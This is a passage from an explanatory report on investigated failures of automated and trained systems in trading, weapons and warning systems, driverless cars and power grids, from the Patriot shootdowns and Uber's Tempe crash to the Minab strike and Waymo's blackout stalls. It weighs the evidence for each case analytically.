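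Opendoor also relied on automated valuations and bought more homes than Zillow that quarter, but did not report a comparable write-down. Slower price growth therefore cannot explain the whole difference between them. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and demand for homes fell, so it too was vulnerable to market changes. Zillow's case is good evidence that a trained model can contribute to large losses through purchases that people approve. The public evidence is not detailed enough to show how much of the $304 million came from the forecasts, the sellers' choices or the managers' decisions.

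### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Over about a day, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, according to the data company CoinGlass. The true total may have been higher, because some exchanges did not publish every forced closure.

Most of these positions used leverage, which lets a trader control a large position with a small deposit. At ten times leverage, a $10,000 deposit supports $100,000 of Bitcoin, and a 10% fall wipes out the deposit. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point to avoid losing its own money. It does this by selling the Bitcoin, which lowers the price and can force the closure of the next trader's position, as in the cascade calculation described earlier.

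The way exchanges valued deposits added to the losses. Some traders on Binance, the largest exchange, had backed their positions with deposits of USDe, a token meant to stay worth about a dollar. It fell to roughly 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued the deposits at its own market's prices, so these traders could lose their positions because of a shortage of buyers on that one exchange. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to users affected by the fall in USDe and two other tokens.

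Some exchanges then used automatic deleveraging, which closes profitable positions when losing traders' deposits and the exchange's reserves cannot cover the losses. This could hurt even cautious traders. If someone owned a coin and had also bet on its price falling to offset any loss, the exchange could close the bet and leave them holding the falling coin.

Exchanges used fixed rules to decide when to close positions, how to value deposits and in what order to close profitable positions. It is less clear how the trading firms that normally buy when prices fall decided to withdraw, or whether any used trained models. The evidence is also weaker than for the Flash Crash, because it comes mainly from exchanges, traders and data companies. One exception is Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, where outsiders can check the forced closures.

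### Has any inquiry blamed a trained model?

No published official inquiry appears to blame a trained model for a market crash. Besides the Flash Crash, officials have investigated the sudden swing in US government bond prices on October 15, 2014, and the fall of the pound on October 7, 2016. Both inquiries discussed automated trading, but neither found a single cause or blamed a trained model.

This is only weak evidence that trained models were not involved, because investigators usually work from trading records. The data Kirilenko and colleagues used include the account, price, quantity and time of each trade, but not the software that chose it. A hand-written rule and a trained model can send the same order. The mutual fund company's 9% rule is known because the regulators described its settings, but the trades of the 16 high-frequency accounts do not show how their owners built their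 programs.

To show that a trained model caused a crash, investigators would need the exact version that was running and the inputs it received. They could then rerun it with different inputs to find out what made it sell. They would also need to estimate what other traders would have done if it had not sold. The dispute over the Flash Crash has continued because this is difficult to estimate.

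## Investigated failures in weapons and warning systems

Armed forces relied on automated systems to classify threats long before they used trained models. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Both systems followed hand-written rules. Armed forces have since used trained systems in several wars, but there is much less public evidence about how those systems have performed.

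### How a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, sorts them into types and fires missiles to intercept them. Early on March 23, 2003, local time, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

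The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent from about 18,000 feet, its flight profile met the criteria programmed into the battery's computer for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them.

The battery also requested a coded radio reply from the aircraft, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely, although the Tornado's transponder could not have answered in either mode without power.

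The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, as their self-defence rules allowed. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

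US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. Its officials blamed the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. It called the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal described them as newly trained. Both descriptions could be true, since the inquiry criticized the training for covering generic threats but not false alarms.

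On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot. This time, the battery was in contact with an air-defence headquarters. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the headquarters, which also labelled the aircraft's path a missile track. Better communications alone would therefore not have prevented every such error.

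### Built for a different kind of attack

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's software, displays and procedures were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq.

| | What the system suited or assumed | Conditions in Iraq in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | Heavy attacks that leave little time for people to decide | Nine ballistic missiles engaged in 30 days |
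| Friendly aircraft | Few enough for operators to trust a largely automatic system | About 41,000 flights |
| Anti-radiation missiles | Many types from around the world | The smaller range of threats known to come from Iraq |
| Shared information | Regular data from other air-defence systems | Weak links, sometimes even to battalion headquarters |

The large number of friendly aircraft had the same effect as the label shift described earlier. Suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In Iraq, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would be false. A crew trained to trust the system would be right to do so in the heavy attack but not in Iraq, where the batteries actually engaged nine enemy missiles and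 shot down two friendly aircraft.

Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The British inquiry wanted the system's classification criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. That would have reduced false alarms, but it could have led the system to miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

The board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead stresses decisions made before the war, and attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. More control would have helped only if crews had the training and information to use it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on his 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. Breaking Defense quotes his argument that an automated system with a poorly trained crew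 becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that Soviet forces were already on alert because they had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Oko then reported four more launches and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

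Oko's satellites detected missiles by the glow of their exhaust. They viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space instead of the Earth's bright surface. That night, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds reached the sensor. The software classified the bright spots as launches.

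The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and colleagues checking the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radars could detect missiles only later in their flight, so he had to decide without radar data.

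The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, confirmed the false alarm. But the account of Petrov's reasoning comes almost entirely from interviews Petrov gave years later, in which he also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain. The sunlight explanation comes from later accounts of the Soviet investigation, whose full records are not public.

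The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is more doubtful. He could report a warning but could not order a launch, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. Oko only provided warnings and did not control weapons. The danger was that leaders with very little time might have acted on those warnings.

### Which lessons apply to trained systems

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes Patriot as an early military use of expert systems. People had written its criteria, so the British inquiry could identify them as too broad and engineers could tighten them. A trained classifier would have had no written criteria to tighten, and retraining it to recognise Tornados might also have changed how it classified other aircraft.

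Trained models have the same problem with rare threats. Oko gave the false warning its highest confidence rating, and trusting a high score from a trained model carries the same danger.

Evidence from outside the system helps in both cases. Petrov compared the warning with what he expected of a nuclear attack, which was not among Oko's inputs. The crew that fired on the Tornado had only a minute to decide and very little outside information. A person supervising a trained model with so little time and outside information would have just as little basis for rejecting its answer.

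### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that can dive at a target and explode. Its maker, STM, has advertised that the drone uses machine learning to recognise targets. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that retreating forces in Libya had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

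The panel described what the weapon could do, but did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in a particular attack, or that one had killed anybody. Some news reports nevertheless took the description to mean that a drone had killed people autonomously for the first time. STM said that an operator had to approve each attack. The report is therefore good evidence that such weapons were present in Libya, but not that they operated autonomously there.

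The evidence that software controls the last part of some attacks is clearer in Ukraine. Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that an operator guides a drone to the area and identifies a target, and the software then steers the drone into it. This lets the drone finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts its radio link. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said a person makes the final decision to strike, Air Force Times reported. This is the same division of authority as in the "fire and forget" missiles described earlier.

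Under this arrangement, the operator cannot stop the software if, after the link fails, it loses the target behind a tree and locks onto a different vehicle. Neither Arquilla nor the companies quantify this risk, and no published inquiry appears to have investigated such a case. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian company director quoted earlier on camouflage, considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, but this is a manufacturer's judgement rather than a measured error rate.

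### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to help choose targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender rates how likely individuals are to belong to armed groups. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers.

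The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that the army knew that about 10% of its selections were wrong. If that rate held across the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One source said the training data included civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives. A model trained on such data could learn to flag other civilians with similar jobs and habits, and a test using the same labels would count those errors as correct answers.

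The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. Neither side has released the data that would settle the dispute. Arquilla attributes the high number of civilian deaths partly to people deferring to the software, but the death toll alone is not enough to distinguish the effect of the software's errors from that of the army's decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept.

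### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

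**Official findings.** The Pentagon had not announced a cause as of November 22, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed an article in The Atlantic. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the delay that followed to a need for further examination. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids Until* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until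 after the November elections.

The UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in one other strike. This finding concerns the legality of the attacks and does not by itself establish what part any software played.

In March, two sources told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In July, three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior officers ignored the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

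Bloomberg later reported more details from officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for checking targets. Some staff also relied too heavily on the Maven system, expecting it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

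EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Both can be true, because a person could have approved Maven's recommendation.

**Inference.** *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, infers that faulty historical data caused the strike and calls this a human error. Matviyuk reached a similar view but had no inside knowledge. Arquilla calls the strike a failure of both people and machines, because nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

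None of these accounts describes a trained model mistaking a school for a military building in an up-to-date image. If an outdated record was the main cause, narrow training data was not the main problem, because even a perfect image-recognition model cannot correct a database entry that nobody uses it to check. But if staff believed that Maven was checking such entries, having the tool may have made them less careful. Only the Pentagon's records could show whether either of these things happened.

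### The military case for speed and accuracy

Supporters of these systems point out that the people and procedures they replace also make deadly mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. A system that compared every target with current maps, images and lists of protected sites could prevent some such errors. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people had missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg.

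In defence, speed can save lives. The Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Slower procedures might have spared the two friendly aircraft, but they might also have let a missile through.

The best-known evidence on ground attacks concerns staffing. By 2022, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds while people kept the final decision. But smaller staffs and faster work don't show that targeting is more accurate, and in the published figures described earlier, Maven was worse than human analysts at identifying objects.

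US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average. The time spent analysing each target can't be calculated from the strike rate, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare fixed targets months ahead. Arquilla's figure of just under three minutes per target is therefore misleading, since he derives it from an average of about 500 targets a day over the opening weeks. The time each person spent checking a target is not public, and RUSI says the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

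### How secrecy limits the evidence

The Patriot shootdowns are unusually well documented, partly because the victims were allies. British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Families in Gaza or Minab have no comparable access to the attackers' records. Even for the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board's full report remains secret, and its public summary says there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

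Armed forces also choose which figures to release. The Pentagon reported 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the Iran war, according to 72news.ru, but that number does not show how many the military had identified correctly. The Pentagon stopped holding press conferences after early May and refused requests by members of Congress to visit bases in the region. To calculate an error rate, outsiders would need the number of targets a system recommended, the number that people rejected and the results of checks after each strike.

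Leaks fill some of these gaps, but they are selective too. An officer may prefer to blame the software, while a contractor may prefer to blame the data, and journalists cannot always see the documents behind either claim. Several outlets repeating the same Bloomberg story count as only one source.

Militaries have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit any weakness made public. Independent testing could provide some of the missing evidence without revealing details of real attacks. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, recommends physical test ranges and standard evaluation methods. She warns that relying only on simulation could leave dangerous faults undiscovered until a weapon is in use.

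## Investigated failures in power, transport and other infrastructure

Infrastructure failures are harder to hide than weapons failures because they happen in public and agencies can often demand records. In two well-documented cases, Waymo's stalled taxis in San Francisco and Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the driving systems combined learned components with hand-written rules. The accuracy of electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns is a direct measure of how trained models perform when conditions change. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal came from conventional automatic protection, and no trained model is known to have failed.

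### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many driverless taxis run by Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

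Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

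The number of cars that stalled is uncertain. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., but SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 taxis stalled. The higher figure may be a count of stops, since one car can stop several times. Fast Company reviewed government documents and found almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. If that is right, there was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings, though some stops may have happened away from traffic signals.

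At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car manually. SFCTA reported that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the texts suggest that nobody told the mayor immediately, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

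### Why the fallback failed at scale

Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for a single car. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. But a small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, and in a blackout many need it at once.

Suppose ten remote workers take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send 10 requests a minute, most get a quick answer. If a blackout raises this to 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. A real queue would grow less steadily, because waiting cars may send no new requests, while the traffic they block can cause other cars to need help. Waymo has not published the figures needed to repeat this calculation for its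 fleet.

Perception played some part, since a car that could assess every junction with confidence would not need to request help. But by Waymo's account, the cars usually handled dark signals correctly. A car that needs help at a few percent of dark signals causes little trouble when one signal fails but can contribute to gridlock when hundreds fail. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this. The trading firms' individually reasonable pauses during the Flash Crash had a similar combined effect.

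Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a check when the car's judgement is wrong, and it may not help much in an emergency that looks different. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

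### What regulators have learned since

California's two regulators of driverless taxis, the utilities commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), said they were looking into the stoppage. Neither appears to have published a finding on its cause, so the explanation still depends heavily on Waymo's account.

In January 2026, a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), he declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised for the disruption but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

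Waymo shared some data on stoppages, but SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the commission that the city's records could not fully show the effect on emergency services. The agency asked the state to require emergency plans from driverless-car companies. Commission staff later requested Waymo's procedures for rider safety during disruptions, and the company supplied them in May, according to a letter by Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission.

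Waymo's cars worsened traffic jams again on July 4, and the mayor contacted the state about it (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). On November 17, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways over an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The order concerns another situation in which the usual road layout no longer applies, though it is not a finding about the blackout.

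### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Uber's fatal test-car crash shows that a human fallback can fail even when the person has only one car to supervise. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

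The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path using its previous positions and a goal typical of its category. For example, it expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. It had no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it might still have used Herzberg's measured speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

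Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions. Suppose three readings place an object 6, 5 and then 4 metres left of the car's path. Together they show that it is approaching, but the last reading alone does not.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
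| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

With 1.2 seconds left, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian and needed to brake hard. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause dangerous manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid the collision, and the system was designed to respond by giving an alert and slowing gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also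 disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a second limit, on how quickly braking could increase, meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 18 mph without the second limit. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even with both limits. The failure to predict Herzberg's path earlier therefore probably mattered more than the one-second delay.

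The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators. The missing goal, the discarded positions and the braking delay were design decisions, so training data alone does not explain the crash. The system may have kept changing its classification because it had learned from few examples of people pushing bicycles across a road at night, but the NTSB's findings do not establish this.

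The car was also within its operating domain. Uber's tests in the area excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the board that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is a useful check on the repair, but the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

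### Electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Grid operators and electricity companies forecast demand every day and can later compare each forecast with actual use. This makes it possible to measure a trained model's accuracy before and after the lockdowns began in spring 2020, a comparison that neither driving case provides.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested the kind of model that the French electricity company EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. It adds together the effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand, all estimated from past data. The researchers trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They measured its average error as a percentage of actual demand and compared it with several corrected versions:

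| Forecast | Sept 1, 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Updated daily, with an abrupt change allowed on March 16 | Not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

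The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month. This was largely concept shift, since demand on a Tuesday was now lower than it had been in the same weather. Recent demand was one of the model's inputs, but this did not correct the error. For example, the model had learned that demand jumps between Sunday and Monday, and it kept predicting that jump after every day had come to resemble a Saturday.

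EDF's specialists corrected the forecasts by hand in the first weeks. Updating the model automatically was difficult because it consisted of 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day. After a week of lockdown, each had only seven new examples to learn from. Obst and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which adjusts a model after each observation in a way that can be simplified to

new weight = old weight + gain × latest forecast error

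A larger gain lets the model adapt faster but makes it react more to random variation. The researchers raised the gain sharply at the start of the lockdown, which reduced the first month's error from 3.66% to 2.73% in one version of the filter. The method therefore worked best when a person adjusted it for the change in conditions.

Italy had entered lockdown a week before France, so the researchers also transferred the change in Italian demand to the French model. This helped on the first two days, before there were any useful French data. Later it made the forecasts worse than the uncorrected ones because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. Treating every day as a Saturday performed badly by itself, but it underestimated demand while the other methods overestimated it. Including it in the weighted combination reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

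These results come from a test on past data with measured temperatures, so they exclude weather forecast errors. Real operators had similar trouble. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) reported in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that California's grid operator overestimated demand by 5.39% on sampled days in April 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier, despite a month of manual adjustments. According to S&P Global, the operator attributed its larger errors to the lack of historical data on pandemics. In Germany, forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the average error changed direction but did not grow.

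New York's grid operator compared its usual model with a separate "COVID model" and did extra training (Alonge and Edelson, 2020, *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*). Chen and colleagues added phone data on how much people were travelling, which earlier models had not needed. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that such data could reduce errors by 2 to 4 percentage points.

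Models that adapted to the lockdown could then underestimate demand after it ended. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes one-year forecasts that started from the low demand of spring 2020 and stayed too low for much of the year. Forecasters could not simply restore the old model everywhere, either. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that demand at a building complex in Melbourne did not fully return to its earlier pattern after the first lockdown.

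The forecasting errors raised costs and made grids harder to run, but they do not appear to have caused a major blackout. Specialists could see each day's error and correct the next forecast, and lower demand left more power stations available. An equally large underestimate during a severe cold spell would be more dangerous because the grid might have little spare capacity.

### The Iberian blackout

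At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity in under 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The official investigation found a cascade in which rising voltage disconnected generators, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to weaknesses in voltage control, protection settings and manual switching, so the blackout was not a failure of trained models.

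Grid voltage depends partly on reactive power, which sustains the magnetic and electric fields in equipment but does no useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When voltage rises above a set limit, automatic protection disconnects a generator to prevent damage. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and protection may disconnect another generator.

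| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each loss was larger than the one before, as in the earlier cascade formula when g is above 1. The grid already had several weaknesses. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many solar and wind plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 10 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 5 when its output fell to 50, even if the voltage was already too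 high.

Operators could also lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had to do this manually, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of it earlier, when oscillations on the grid caused low voltage. Their measures against the oscillations worked, but also reduced the load on power lines, which raised the voltage again.

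The automatic emergency plans activated but could not stop the collapse. They were hand-written rules for a different emergency, a shortage of generation, and they respond by disconnecting customers, which can raise the voltage further. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning had found the grid secure against the loss of any single component. Some of the tests of trained grid models described earlier also cover only the loss of a single component.

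A trained controller would not necessarily have done better. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the incident as continental Europe's first blackout involving a cascade of this kind, so training data drawn only from the region's past blackouts would have contained no example of one. Engineers could have simulated one only if they had thought to include both rising voltage and the real protection settings, many of which did not match official requirements or the grid's needs.

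### How much control trained models have

Trained models are well established in electricity forecasting but seem to have little direct control over power grids. Protective relays and generator protection generally follow settings that engineers choose. So do most water systems, where a controller might start a pump when a tank falls to a set level. Railways use hand-written signalling rules to keep trains apart, and driverless metros generally do too. Operators in all three industries appear to use trained models mainly to predict demand, find leaks and spot worn equipment.

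There appears to be no comprehensive public count, so this is a general picture rather than a measured share. The boundary between advice and control can also be unclear. If scheduling software automatically turns a demand forecast into instructions for power stations, the forecasting model affects the grid even though it operates no switches. Driverless taxis are a much clearer case of systems with learned components acting alone in public, because nobody in the car can take over.

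### What incident reports leave out

Major failures receive far more attention than minor ones. European rules require an expert panel to investigate the most serious grid incidents, but if a trained model suggests the wrong pump setting at a waterworks and an operator notices the mistake, outsiders will probably never learn of it. Records of such near misses would be especially useful for judging how often models fail and how often people catch the errors.

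Good data can be hard to get even in a major investigation. The panel investigating the Iberian blackout had significant difficulty obtaining good records from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Some records were still missing when the panel published its first report, six months after the blackout.

As in trading, published records may not show whether a system's behaviour came from data or from written rules. The lack of confirmed cases in grids, water and rail could therefore mean that the models are reliable, that few of them control anything, or that nobody has identified their failures.

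## Surveys and operating records

The lack of confirmed failures could simply mean that few trained models control anything important. Researchers can test this by surveying firms about what they let AI do, and can use records of trades and car journeys to see how often automated systems have problems.

### How much authority British firms give AI agents

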